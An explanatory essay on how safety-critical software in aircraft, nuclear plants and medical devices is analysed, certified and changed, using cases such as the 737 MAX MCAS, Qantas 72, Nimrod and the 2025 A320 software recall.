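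MCAS behaved as specified in both accidents. Bloomfield and Rushby call the crashes a "typical (but egregious)" failure to address the hazard of a single sensor fault. A new hazard analysis of the 2016 version should have caught that hazard if it had included a failed sensor, repeated activations and a crew facing multiple alarms.

### Accidents in which every part works

Leveson and Turner wrote that most accidents are "system accidents", which arise from complex interactions between components and activities. Each part can work as specified while the combination is dangerous. On Ariane 5, the guidance units shut down as programmed and the nozzles moved as the main computer commanded. An analyst who combines estimates of how often each part breaks will not find such an accident, because no part has to break.

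Her hazard analysis method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), therefore focuses on how a system is controlled. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of the system's controllers, including people and organisations, showing the commands each one gives and the feedback it receives. For each command, such as MCAS's command to push the nose down, the analysts ask how it could be unsafe.

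| How a command can be unsafe | The nose-down command from MCAS |
|---|---|
| It is missing when needed | The nose rises towards a stall and the pilots feel too little resistance |
| It comes when it should not | MCAS pushes the nose down although the angle of attack is normal |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | MCAS acts after the pilots have already begun to lower the nose |
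| It lasts too long or ends too soon | MCAS keeps pushing, or starts again each time the pilots pull up |

The analysts then ask why each of these might happen. A single broken sensor could give MCAS a false reading of the angle and cause it to push the nose down at the wrong time. The pilots also control the stabilizer, so the analysts have to ask why they might fail to correct the error. They might not know that MCAS existed, since Boeing had left it out of their manuals, or the other alarms might distract them. Engineers can use these answers to write new requirements, such as comparing both sensors and limiting MCAS to one activation. Boeing made both changes before the aircraft returned to service.

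System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) would probably have raised the right questions about the 737 MAX in 2016, but the MAX is an easy test now that the causes of its crashes are known. The method also depends on analysts taking unlikely combinations of events seriously, and it doesn't estimate how likely each combination is. An analysis of a whole aircraft can produce a very long list of them, and someone still has to decide which ones justify a redesign.

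### Has verification ever caused a crash?

The MAX fits the claim, made by Bloomfield and Rushby in 2024, that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure of verification. Other events fit it less easily. (Airbus's 2025 recall of A320 flight control software came after they wrote.)

In October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, twice pitched down suddenly while cruising near Learmonth, Australia, injuring more than 100 people. One of its three air data units had sent false spikes in angle-of-attack data to the flight control computers. The computers filtered out such spikes by ignoring new readings for 1.2 seconds and using the last good value. But if another spike was present when the 1.2 seconds ended, they could treat it as valid. That happened on this flight, and the computers pushed the nose down to prevent a stall that was not happening. Australian investigators knew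 of no other such case in 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340.

The program seems to have implemented the filter's design correctly, which would make this a design or requirements error. However, Bloomfield and Rushby define verification to include checking the design against the aircraft's safety requirements, as well as the code against the design. One of those requirements is that no single fault may cause a catastrophe. If a similar rule for less severe failures covered a dangerous pitch-down caused by one faulty unit, then the filter's design violated it and verification missed the violation. Qantas 72 may therefore be a counterexample under their own definition.

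An Airbus A400M military transport crashed near Seville in May 2015 on a test flight before delivery, killing four of the six crew. According to Airbus and press accounts of the investigation, workers installing software had accidentally erased data that the computers on three of the four engines needed to interpret their torque sensors. Those engines stopped responding properly soon after take-off. The code had no known error, but nobody verified the finished product by checking before the flight that the installed software was complete. Bloomfield and Rushby could reasonably exclude the crash, because the aircraft was not yet in service and the verification of the design was not at fault.

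Their claim also covers only accidents. In August 2005, a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 pitched up and climbed about 3,000 feet without a command after leaving Perth. A plain software error, which certification had missed, had let its air data unit use readings from an accelerometer that had failed four years earlier. The crew took control and landed safely. The incident does not count against the claim because nobody was hurt.

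The claim therefore seems right about fatal airliner crashes caused by code that did not meet its written requirements. Turkey Point and the Therac-25 show that it does not extend to nuclear power or medical devices.

### Can every failure become a requirements error?

A sceptic can object that the claim is nearly impossible to disprove. Whenever software does something harmful, an investigator can say afterwards that a requirement should have forbidden it, so the same events can support either description.

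| Case | As a design, coding or installation error | As a requirements error |
|---|---|---|
| Therac-25, Tyler | The program missed quick corrections | No one required it to compare the beam with the turntable |
| Turkey Point | A real signal held the blocking signal in place | No one spelled out what should happen in each simulated emergency |
| Ariane 501 | The program converted a number without protection | The specification left out the trajectory |
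| Qantas 72 | The filter accepted a false spike | No one required it to handle spikes 1.2 seconds apart |
| A400M | Installers erased engine data | No one required the engines to refuse to start without it |

Experts have disagreed in this way about Ariane. Lions attributed the loss to specification and design errors in the software. Within months, Le Lann (1996), in *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, argued that the real causes were system engineering faults in how the project had captured the rocket's requirements and designed its computing system as a whole.

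Classifying failures using only documents written before the accident can limit relabelling. If a written requirement already forbade what the software did, verification failed. Turkey Point was clearly a verification failure by this rule, because its specification said that a real signal must end the self-test. The Therac-25 cannot be classified this way because it had no proper specification. Perversely, a company that writes vague requirements will seldom have a verification failure under this rule.

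The label affects how companies spend money. If managers conclude that verification never fails, they may move money from checking code to analysing hazards, although aircraft code may have its good record because of that checking. Leveson and Turner warn that naming a single cause is usually a serious mistake. Ariane 501 had at least four causes: the unprotected conversion, the missing trajectory, the order to shut down and the cancelled simulation. Correcting any one of them would probably have saved the rocket, and only some were mistakes in the requirements.

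## How is the argument for safety made, and who judges it?

The authority that approves a new aircraft, reactor or pump has to judge whether any requirement is missing without the hindsight that accident investigators have. It relies mostly on documents that the applicant has written. Regulators of aviation, British nuclear power and American medical devices each expect a different kind of argument in those documents.

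### Three routes to approval

An aircraft manufacturer normally shows that its software meets the objectives of DO-178C. The developer agrees on a plan with the authority, then collects evidence for each objective, such as test results and review records. Someone acting for the authority checks the evidence. The developer doesn't have to argue that the objectives are the right ones, because the committee that wrote the standard already chose them.

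British nuclear operators write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular plant is safe enough for its use. *Safety Cases* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2020) traces the practice to the nuclear industry of the 1950s and notes that new British defence and railway systems now need safety cases too. The operator is responsible for the case and must keep it up to date. It must show that it has made risks "as low as reasonably practicable", which means improving the plant until the next improvement would cost grossly more than it is worth. The regulator then looks for weaknesses in the argument. Meeting a standard counts as evidence but is not sufficient by itself.

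Most American infusion pumps reach the market by a route called 510(k), after a section of the law. The manufacturer must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, known as the predicate. It submits a table comparing the two on features such as intended patients, flow accuracy and the time taken to detect a blocked tube. FDA expects most new pumps to differ technically from their predicates, so the manufacturer must also show that the new pump is as safe and effective as the predicate and raises no different questions of safety. A device that fails this test may need full premarket approval, which is much more demanding.

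| | DO-178C | British nuclear safety case | US 510(k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the applicant shows | The software meets every objective for its level | This plant is safe enough for this use | The device is as safe and effective as one already on sale |
| Who supplied the reasoning | The committee that wrote the standard | The plant's operator | Partly, whoever judged the earlier device |
| How it can go wrong | The objectives may not suit a new kind of system | The argument may be persuasive but false | The earlier device may be unsafe |

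### The argument missing from DO-178C

DO-178C specifies what developers should do but seldom explains why this makes an aircraft safe. Working for the FAA, NASA researchers Holloway and Graydon (2018) tried to recover that explanation in *Explicate '78* by rewriting the standard as an assurance case, which is like a safety case but can also cover other properties, such as security. They kept close to the text and did not guess at reasons it didn't give.

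An analysis of DO-178C, the aviation software standard, found that the whole standard rests on one inference, that software is safe because it is correct. Correct software can still be dangerous, so the inference holds in aviation only because a separate safety process, outside DO-178C, is supposed to put everything necessary for safety into the requirements. If those requirements lead the aircraft into a dangerous state, developers who follow DO-178C will build software that does the same, as happened with MCAS on the 737 MAX. The separate process also assigns the software's level, which determines how rigorously developers must check it. If it assigns Level D, one of the least demanding levels, to a program that could destroy the aircraft, the developers are more likely to miss critical errors.

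Holloway and Graydon say that some critics of DO-178C seem unaware of this dependence. They also warn that the standard alone would work badly in an industry where software developers write their own requirements.

The reasons for individual objectives were even harder to find. Members of the committee that revised the standard had tried to write a complete rationale. They broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary, but not on why, and they agreed even less on which objectives belonged at which level. Some gaps affect what developers have to prove. DO-178C says that requirements documents should be complete, but none of its objectives directly requires anyone to show that they are. Holloway and Graydon suspect that assessors fill such gaps differently, which may be why companies report needing very different amounts of work to get approval.

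An industry can use a standard successfully without knowing why it works, but then it struggles to predict whether the standard will suit something new. In workshop slides, Rushby (2016) admitted that nobody really knows why the previous version, DO-178B, worked. He thought this made it hard to predict the effect of changes such as unmanned aircraft sharing the airspace. Revision is also slow. DO-178B appeared in 1992 and its successor was not ready until 2011, even though the committee was only updating the standard.

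Holloway and Graydon found the standard's main arguments reasonable in general, but said that nobody could judge the supporting arguments without the details of a real project. They saw this as a good reason for the FAA's practice of approving software only as part of a specific product.

### A safety case for one pump function

A safety case makes the reasoning explicit, so a reviewer can disagree with a particular step. FDA's *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014) recommends, but does not require, that pump manufacturers present their 510(k) evidence in this form. The agency first tested the idea in a trial programme, according to FDA's *Safety Assurance Case* (2014). The guidance describes three elements of a safety case: a claim about the system, evidence such as test data, and an argument that explains why the evidence is enough to support the claim.

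Air in an infusion line can enter a vein and block the circulation. Suppose a manufacturer builds a pump with an ultrasonic sensor that detects air in the tube as it leaves the pump. A small part of its safety case might look like this:

| Element | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The pump stops when air enters the line, before the air reaches the patient |
| Argument, step 1 | The sensor detects every bubble large enough to cause harm |
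| Evidence for step 1 | In 300 tests with the smallest harmful bubble, the sensor detected all 300 |
| Argument, step 2 | The pump stops long before the bubble can reach the patient |
| Evidence for step 2 | The motor always stopped within half a second of detection, and an analysis of the code found nothing that could delay it |

The second step depends on a calculation. The tube between the sensor and the patient holds 7 millilitres. At the pump's fastest rate of 1,200 millilitres an hour, a third of a millilitre flows each second, so the bubble takes 21 seconds to reach the patient. Half a second is therefore quick enough.

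A perfect test result is weaker evidence for the first step than it looks. If a sensor detects 300 bubbles out of 300, the manufacturer can be 95% confident only that it misses fewer than about one in 100. The manufacturer needs to explain in the safety case whether that is good enough, and FDA asks manufacturers to justify the limits they choose.

A reviewer could also raise a more basic doubt, that air may enter the line beyond the sensor. The FDA lists a loose or broken tube among the causes of air in the line. If a connector near the patient's arm comes loose, air can enter there without passing the sensor. More bubble tests would not settle this doubt, because in all of them the air passed the sensor. The manufacturer could add a second sensor near the patient or use connectors that lock. Or it could limit the claim to air that passes the sensor and write another claim about air that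 enters beyond it.

The reviewer might also doubt that stopping the pump is safe. In its guidance, the FDA asks manufacturers to consider hazards that a safety mechanism creates, including acting at the wrong time or for too long. Leveson's hazard analysis method covers these same hazards, and the guidance cites her book. If each pump stops needlessly once every 1,000 hours, a hospital running 200 pumps day and night will have about five false stops a day. An interruption can be fatal for some patients, and nurses may start ignoring the alarm.

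A more sensitive sensor would probably cause more false stops. To address this concern, the manufacturer might let the pump ignore bubbles too small to matter and test how quickly nurses respond to a stopped pump. It could also tell hospitals to keep a second pump ready for patients who cannot tolerate an interruption.

Both doubts are about what the manufacturer left out, so FDA recommends a separate argument that the hazard analysis is complete. FDA reviewers also compare the finished safety case with reports of problems from pumps already in use.

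### The Nimrod safety case

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot, exposed pipe, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, the Nimrod Review (2009), called the loss a purely technical failure in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017).

The Nimrod's safety case should have identified the danger. It took nearly four years to produce and cost more than £400,000, according to extracts from the Review in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The Review called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people involved assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so the work became a paperwork exercise. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*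 adds that the Review found problems, including excessive length, in many of the defence ministry's other safety cases.

MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* uses the Nimrod as an example of a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but do little to make it safe. The Nimrod shows that a safety case does not prevent such a culture. It does not show that safety cases are worse than the alternatives, because people can also complete the paperwork for a standard without making the system safer.

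People who set out to support a conclusion tend to notice evidence for it and overlook evidence against it, which psychologists call confirmation bias. An engineer whose task is to argue that a pump is safe may therefore miss signs that it isn't, even when working hard. Leveson developed this criticism in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), and Habli and colleagues, who work on safety cases themselves, accept confirmation bias as a credible concern.

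The regulator may come to share the bias. In *NYTimes* (2014), a thread on the System Safety Mailing List, one participant summarised Leveson's view that a safety case draws the regulator into the applicant's way of thinking, when the regulator should act as an opponent. Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist, asked why the engineers who approve designs on the FAA's behalf did not then suffer from the same bias "in spades". Many of these engineers work for the manufacturers, and five years later the investigations of the 737 MAX suggested that some of them might have the bias.

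### Writing down the doubts

Bloomfield and Rushby were among the first to propose structured safety cases, and have since developed a stricter version called Assurance 2.0. It tries to counter confirmation bias by making doubts, called defeaters, part of the case. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) defines a defeater as anything that weakens or invalidates a safety claim. If the claim is that a small drone can fly safely in the current wind, a defeater might be unexpected turbulence higher up.

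The team must resolve every defeater before it relies on the claim. It can show that the doubt is unfounded, or change the design or the claim so that the doubt no longer applies. If some risk remains, the team must record it and justify accepting it. Bloomfield and Rushby want the finished argument to be "indefeasible", meaning no credible new information would overturn it. In the pump example, the loose connector defeats the original claim, so the manufacturer must change the pump or reword the claim before relying on it.

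This is a good answer to Leveson in principle, because engineers have to attack the case as well as defend it. But it works only if someone thinks of the right doubts. A team can look thorough by listing and resolving twenty easy ones. Gohar and colleagues warn that poor records make it possible to game audits this way. They propose a standard card that records who raised each doubt, why it matters, how the team dealt with it and what risk is left. So far they have tried it on only two systems, without user studies.

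Recording a doubt does not force anyone to act on it. The Nimrod Review found that the contractor had left more than 40% of the hazards in the safety case marked as open, yet the ministry accepted the work as complete. Assurance 2.0 would have forbidden accepting the safety case with those hazards open, but any competent reviewer who had read it would also have rejected it.

### Do safety cases make anything safer?

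Direct evidence that safety cases work is poor, as Habli and colleagues acknowledge. The main study they found relied on published papers, few of them empirical, and on interviews about people's own experience. They regard reports of successful projects as little more than detailed anecdotes. Researchers can rarely get better evidence, because companies keep most safety cases confidential and no one will pay to build the same reactor twice, once with a safety case and once without. Sujan (2016) also reports criticism that regulators lack evidence of their effectiveness.

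Supporters of safety cases often point to offshore oil, where Britain introduced them after an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Zotov (2021), in *Moving From SMS to Safety Case*, says that the major accidents that used to recur in the North Sea have stopped since then. If such disasters had previously happened once every ten years on average, the chance of 30 years without one would be e⁻³, or about 5%, so the improvement would probably be real. But Britain also moved offshore safety to a different regulator and required better shutdown valves at about the same time, so accident counts cannot separate the effects of these changes. There have also been near misses, including a seven-week gas leak on the Elgin platform in 2012 that did not ignite.

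Habli and colleagues think the useful question is whether safety cases work better than other ways of spending the same money, such as following a detailed standard written for one industry. They also suggest studying how safety cases might help. If they help by making engineers think harder about their system, generating them automatically could remove that benefit.

### When the manufacturer's staff do the checking

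The FAA judges the argument for an airliner's safety, but it has never had enough engineers to check every part, so it delegates much of the work to people in the industry. Since 2009, Boeing has run a unit of employees who act for the FAA while Boeing pays their salaries. When the FAA approved the 737 MAX in 2017, the unit had about 1,500 members, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them.

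Delegation has advantages. Boeing's engineers know the design better than an outsider could, and the FAA can save its own specialists for the hardest questions. But an engineer who delays an aircraft may damage their career. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of the unit members who replied said they had felt undue pressure.

Congress changed the system in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve individual members of such units and assign them advisers from its own staff. Managers who interfere with the members' work can face penalties. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about systems that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the pilot. For critical new features, the FAA must review the assumptions about how pilots will respond, which Boeing got wrong with MCAS, before it may delegate the remaining checks.

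The Act kept delegation, and the unit's members still work for Boeing. An expert panel set up by the Act reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised the unit and made retaliation harder, but that managers could still retaliate, for example through decisions about pay. It is too early to say whether the reform has made new designs safer, because manufacturers certify new airliners so rarely.

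### Faster nuclear licensing with fewer staff

Nuclear regulators do more of the technical review themselves. They can refuse a licence until they have seen the evidence they want, but suppliers own some of it. Nevalainen and colleagues explain that approving a digital system in Finland requires a lot of technical data from suppliers, so plant owners begin negotiating for it while they are still planning the assessment.

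Such reviews are expensive. The American company NuScale said it spent more than $500 million preparing its small reactor design for certification. The NRC accepted the application in March 2017, finished its technical review in August 2020 and certified the design in January 2023. Software was only one part of this work.

In May 2025, Executive Order 14300 required the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. One result is a rule that lets applicants for commercial licences reuse test data and analysis from Department of Energy and Department of Defense reactor projects. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that the NRC received nearly 140 comments on the rule. Supporters called the traditional process slow and expensive. Opponents, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, feared that the rule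 could bypass independent civilian review, because some of the data might be classified and the two departments accept different levels of risk. The NRC replied that it would still review every application independently, and added wording to confirm that its safety standards had not changed.

Reusing data is sensible when the earlier tests match the commercial reactor's design and conditions. Reviewers need experience to judge how close the match is, and the NRC has been losing staff faster than usual. The White House's budget proposal for fiscal 2027 would cut almost 200 more full-time jobs. At a congressional hearing in May 2026, Commissioner Bradley Crowell said that the most senior people were leaving and that interns and fellows would replace them. The NRC can therefore keep all its requirements and still review designs less thoroughly.

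### Private judges in Europe

In the European Union, private organisations called notified bodies, rather than a public regulator like the FDA, assess medical devices that carry more than a low risk. National governments authorise and supervise these bodies, but the manufacturer chooses one and pays its fees. A notified body that is too strict may lose customers to a more lenient competitor.

The weakness of these checks became notorious in 2010, when French inspectors found that the company PIP had been filling breast implants with industrial silicone. A German notified body had certified PIP's quality system for years, but it announced its visits in advance, so PIP could hide the silicone. Since 2021, stricter EU rules have required unannounced inspections and closer supervision of notified bodies.

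At first, far fewer notified bodies qualified under the new rules than had worked under the old ones, so manufacturers had to wait. In 2023 the EU postponed its deadlines for many existing devices to 2027 or 2028, because hospitals might otherwise have run short of them. As a result, some devices approved under the old rules, which had failed to stop PIP, stayed on sale longer.

### What delay costs and what precedent misses

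Strict review delays good products as well as bad ones. Suppose a new pump would prevent 20 serious overdoses a year. Two extra years of review would allow 40 overdoses that the pump could have prevented. Now suppose one new design in ten has a hidden flaw that would cause 300 overdoses before a recall. A review that catches every such flaw prevents an average of 30 overdoses per design, which justifies one extra year of review but not two. Nobody knows these numbers for real pumps, which is one reason people still disagree about how strict review should be.

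The 510(k) route is much quicker and makes good sense for small changes. If a manufacturer changes only the battery of a pump that has worked well for ten years, the old pump's record is better evidence than most new tests. The method is less reliable over many generations. If each new device fails 5% more often than its predicate, comparing the two will probably not reveal the difference. After ten generations, the failure rate is about 1.63 times the original (1.05¹⁰), although each device looked equivalent to the one before. FDA asked the Institute of Medicine to review the route. In 2011 the Institute's committee concluded that the route was not designed to establish safety and effectiveness and should be replaced, but FDA kept it.

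FDA reports a dramatic increase since 2003 in the most serious class of infusion pump recalls, which covers faults that could reasonably be expected to kill or badly injure someone. It traced many of the pumps' problems to their design, so a new pump could match its predicate, the older pump it was compared with, and have the same weakness. FDA responded by asking for a safety case within the 510(k) process, so that manufacturers would have to deal with each hazard whether or not the older pump had. It also said that it might inspect a factory before clearing a pump and refuse clearance if it found serious violations.

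The nuclear industry also reduces the cost of strict review by sharing it among buyers. Nevalainen and colleagues describe how a supplier can have its basic software platform certified once and then sell it to several plants, each of which assesses only its own application. But the certificate normally covers only one version of the software.

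## What happens when approved software is changed?

Regulators approve one version of a program for one setting. Changing a single line creates a program that nobody has tested, although nearly all of it is unchanged. Repeating all the approval work after every change would take so long that manufacturers would leave known faults in place. Engineers therefore need a way to decide how much of the earlier evidence still applies.

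A new setting can invalidate evidence even if the code stays the same, as Ariane 501 showed. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software warns that a product can also change unnoticed, even in the same setting. For example, a supplier may add a microprocessor to a sensor and keep selling it to plants that do not know it now contains software. The task force wants plants to catch such changes when they buy equipment, and to confirm that the version they install is the one that was assessed.

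### Working out what a change affects

Change impact analysis means tracing what a change could affect and deciding which checks to repeat. Suppose an infusion pump shows only the first 20 characters of a drug's name, and nurses confuse two drugs whose names begin the same way. The manufacturer changes the software to show 40 characters. Its engineers follow the traceability links from the changed code to the requirements and tests for the screen, the drug library and the treatment record. They also look for effects the links do not show. For example, longer names take up more memory and may delay messages to the processor that runs the motor.

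If the pump has 800 tests, perhaps 60 concern drug names and another 110 concern memory and timing. The engineers repeat those 170 and write down why the other 630 results still hold. (If the tests run automatically, repeating all 800 may be cheaper than arguing about it.)

An analysis of a software change can fail because nobody thinks of a connection between two systems. In March 2008 an engineer updated a computer on the business network of the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia. The updated program may have had nothing wrong with it, but according to press accounts, restarting the computer reset data on the plant's control system. The safety systems treated the missing data as a fall in cooling water and shut down the reactor, which stayed off for two days.

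For reactor safety systems, the task force does not distinguish major from minor changes, because a small change made wrongly can still affect safety. People who did not propose, design or make the change must review it. The task force recommends making no more than one software change to a safety system at a time once the reactor contains fuel. Plants also need exact records of which version of each file belongs in the system. Without them, someone may install an old file and bring back a fault that developers had already corrected.

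Aviation has similar rules for the tools that developers use to build and check software, which Zietsman (2026) summarises in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*. A developer can reuse an approved tool without further work if the tool and its operating environment are unchanged. If only the environment has changed, the developer must show that the new one is equivalent. If the tool itself has changed, the developer must use an impact analysis to determine how much of the approval to repeat.

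### Who decides whether to ask permission?

Each authority has a test for deciding which software changes need its approval in advance and which a company can handle itself or through a simpler process.

| | Aviation | US nuclear power (10 CFR 50.59) | US medical devices, 510(k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test | Could the change appreciably affect airworthiness? | Does the change meet any of eight criteria, such as a more than minimal increase in the likelihood of a malfunction? | Could the change significantly affect safety or effectiveness? |
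| If not | The company uses a simpler route for minor changes | The plant makes the change, keeps its evaluation and sends the regulator a summary at least every two years | The manufacturer makes the change and keeps its reasons on file |
| If so | The authority approves a major change | The plant applies for a licence amendment | The manufacturer makes a new submission |

European aviation guidance treats nearly any change to the running code of Level A or B software as major if a failure could have serious effects. The exception is a new parameter value within a range that the developer has already verified. If a manufacturer takes a program that met Level C on one aircraft and reuses it on another where its failure could be catastrophic, DO-178C requires the developer to produce the missing Level A evidence.

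The nuclear test compares the change with the safety analysis that supports the plant's licence. One of its eight criteria, which is difficult for software, requires approval if the change could cause a malfunction with a different result from any already analysed. For example, replacing analogue controllers with digital ones that share a program can introduce a common-cause failure that the old analysis did not cover. In 2018 the NRC clarified that plants could argue qualitatively that such a failure is sufficiently unlikely, but it did not intend this for replacing a whole reactor protection system.

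Under the FDA's 2017 guidance on software changes, manufacturers generally need no new submission for a change that only strengthens security or returns the device to its cleared specification. They probably need one if the change creates a new way for the device to cause significant harm, or if it adds a safeguard against such harm. A manufacturer that improves a pump's protection against overdoses may therefore have to wait for FDA clearance. The wait is reasonable because safeguards can also create hazards, but it gives manufacturers a reason to put off improvements.

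In all three sectors, the company that wants the change is usually the first to judge whether it matters. Boeing misjudged this when it kept the old hazard rating for MCAS after making the system more powerful, even though the aircraft was still in development and the regulator was already involved.

### The update that Airbus withdrew

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose dropped without a command. The event lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, according to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the French accident investigators, BEA. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries, according to a preliminary account from the US National Transportation Safety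 Board (NTSB), reproduced on the independent website NTSB Reports (2025). The crew diverted to Tampa.

The suspected cause was an elevator and aileron computer (ELAC), one of the two kinds of computer that control the A320's pitch and roll. On 28 November Airbus (2025) announced that "intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls". A high-energy particle can strike a chip and change a stored 0 to a 1, or the reverse. Engineers call this a single event upset. It does not damage the chip, but the program then works with a wrong number.

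Such particles had always been there, but Airbus was concerned about a recent software version, L104. AeroMorning, a trade site, reports that Airbus told airlines in its alert that the same computer was safe to use with earlier software. Airbus had designed the update to protect against loss of control in flight, according to FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update designed to protect against in-flight loss*.

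The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued an emergency directive on the day of Airbus's announcement. Airlines had to replace L104 with the earlier version, L103+, before an affected aircraft's next flight, though they could first make up to three flights without passengers to get the aircraft to a place where they could do the work. Airbus said around 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected, out of about 11,300 in operation (The National, 2025, citing Airbus data). Airbus reported that by 1 December fewer than 100 still needed the modification.

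FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimated that about 550 of the 2,007 aircraft on the US register might need the work, at three hours each, which suggests why it went so quickly. Airlines could reload L103+, which was already approved and had been in service for years, whereas a newly written correction would have needed fresh evidence first. But by going back, airlines lost whatever protection L104 had added.

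Nobody has yet established the cause. In July 2026, EASA's *Airworthiness Directive AD No.: 2026-0134* (2026) replaced the emergency order and allowed airlines to fit suitable later versions as well as L103+. The agency still called a computer malfunction only a "possible contributing factor", although an EASA notice about the directive attributes the susceptibility to a software update. EASA warned that, in the worst case, the elevators could move sharply enough to overload the aircraft's structure.

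In *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, Daniels (2026), who helped write DO-178C, suspects that L104 added a function that the other channels did not cross-check, and that its software had too little protection of its own. He calls this a guess. When he worked on the Airbus A380's landing gear, his team protected every critical value by storing it three times, once with all its bits reversed. If a particle altered one copy, the program could detect the mismatch and restore the value from the other two.

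If Daniels is right, the impact analysis for L104 should have included a check of whether the new function had the same protection against corrupted data as the old ones. Ordinary tests of the function would probably not have revealed missing protection, because they pass as long as no particle strikes. To find the problem, testers would have had to corrupt the stored values deliberately.

### Approving changes before anyone makes them

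Reviewing each change separately suits software that changes once a year better than it suits a learned model, which the manufacturer may want to retrain whenever new data arrive. FDA therefore lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. In the plan, the manufacturer lists the changes it intends to make, assesses their risks, and specifies how it will test each change and what result will stop a release. If FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission.

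The legal basis for these plans is section 515C of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in December 2022. FDA issued final guidance for AI-enabled devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. The device has to keep its intended use, so a manufacturer could not use a plan to turn a detector of broken wrists into a detector of tumours.

An imaginary program marks chest X-rays that show a collapsed lung. Its sensitivity is the share of X-rays with a collapsed lung that it marks, and its specificity is the share without one that it leaves unmarked. The plan allows retraining on images from new hospitals but no change to the intended patients or the type of scan. The manufacturer must test each new version on 500 X-rays with a collapsed lung and 1,000 without, none of them from the training data. It may release the version only if the results give 95% confidence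 that sensitivity is at least 90% and specificity at least 85%.

With *n* images and a measured rate *p*, an approximate lower limit at 95% confidence is:

*p* − 1.645 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

Suppose the manufacturer trains three new versions.

| Version | Sensitivity (lower limit) | Specificity (lower limit) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 94.0% (92.3%) | 88.0% (86.3%) | Release |
| B | 97.0% (95.7%) | 84.0% (82.1%) | Block |
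| C | 91.0% (88.9%) | 90.0% (88.4%) | Block |

Version B finds the most collapsed lungs but raises too many false alarms. Version C's measured rates are both above the floors, but 500 images are too few to rule out a sensitivity below 90%.

A fixed minimum standard prevents the slow decline that can happen when a manufacturer compares each version only with the one before it. Section 515C similarly requires that a later device on the 510(k) route be compared with the version that FDA cleared, not one altered under the plan.

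Even version A might be dangerous for some patients. It missed 30 of the 500 collapsed lungs. If 25 of the 500 were X-rayed on an old portable machine, and 15 of the misses were among them, its sensitivity for that group would be 40%. The plan would need to set a separate minimum sensitivity for such groups and require enough images from each to test whether the software meets it.

Repeated attempts also weaken the test. A version whose true sensitivity is exactly 90% has about a 5% chance of passing the sensitivity test by luck. If a manufacturer tests ten such versions, each on fresh images, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Reusing images creates another problem, because developers gradually learn which changes score well on them. A good plan therefore limits the number of attempts and specifies when the manufacturer must collect new test images.

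The FDA accepted an early plan in 2020, before the law existed, for Caption Guidance, a program that helps medical staff capture ultrasound images of the heart. Only a small minority of the AI devices on the American market have a plan. There is little evidence of how well the plans work, because manufacturers keep the records of individual updates, so outsiders cannot see how often an update was held back for falling below a performance floor. The method also requires a task narrow enough to test with a few agreed measures, so it is hard to apply to updates of general-purpose models.

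### How faults get back to the designers

Tests before release miss some faults, so designers depend on reports from people who use the product. After the JetBlue flight, the airline told the FAA that the aircraft's second ELAC was faulty. It had replaced the computer, and the new one had passed its test, according to the report quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries*. That was a sensible repair for a broken part, but nothing in the report suggested that thousands of other aircraft might have the same weakness. Airbus identified that possibility by analysing the flight control system.

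American pilots, controllers and mechanics can also report problems in confidence to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the FAA. NASA removes the names, and the FAA generally does not penalise people for unintentional violations that they report within ten days. The system gets roughly 100,000 reports a year, many about mistakes that people would not otherwise admit. But people can report only what they notice, and because reporting is voluntary, a rise in reports may mean that a problem has become more common or only that more people are reporting it.

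US nuclear plants must report certain events to the NRC, usually within 60 days, and the NRC publishes the reports. These are more thorough than most pilots' reports, but they don't cover faults in protection systems that have not yet had to act. Publishing a report also doesn't ensure that other plants act on it, as Turkey Point showed. The task force wants plants to work out both what caused a fault and why earlier checks missed it, and wants suppliers to help their customers share experience with each other.

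Medical device manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again, normally within 30 days. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries. But someone must first suspect the device. If the imaginary X-ray program misses a collapsed lung, the radiologist may miss it too, and nobody will know that the program contributed. A report may also omit the software version, which makes it hard to tell whether an update caused the problem.

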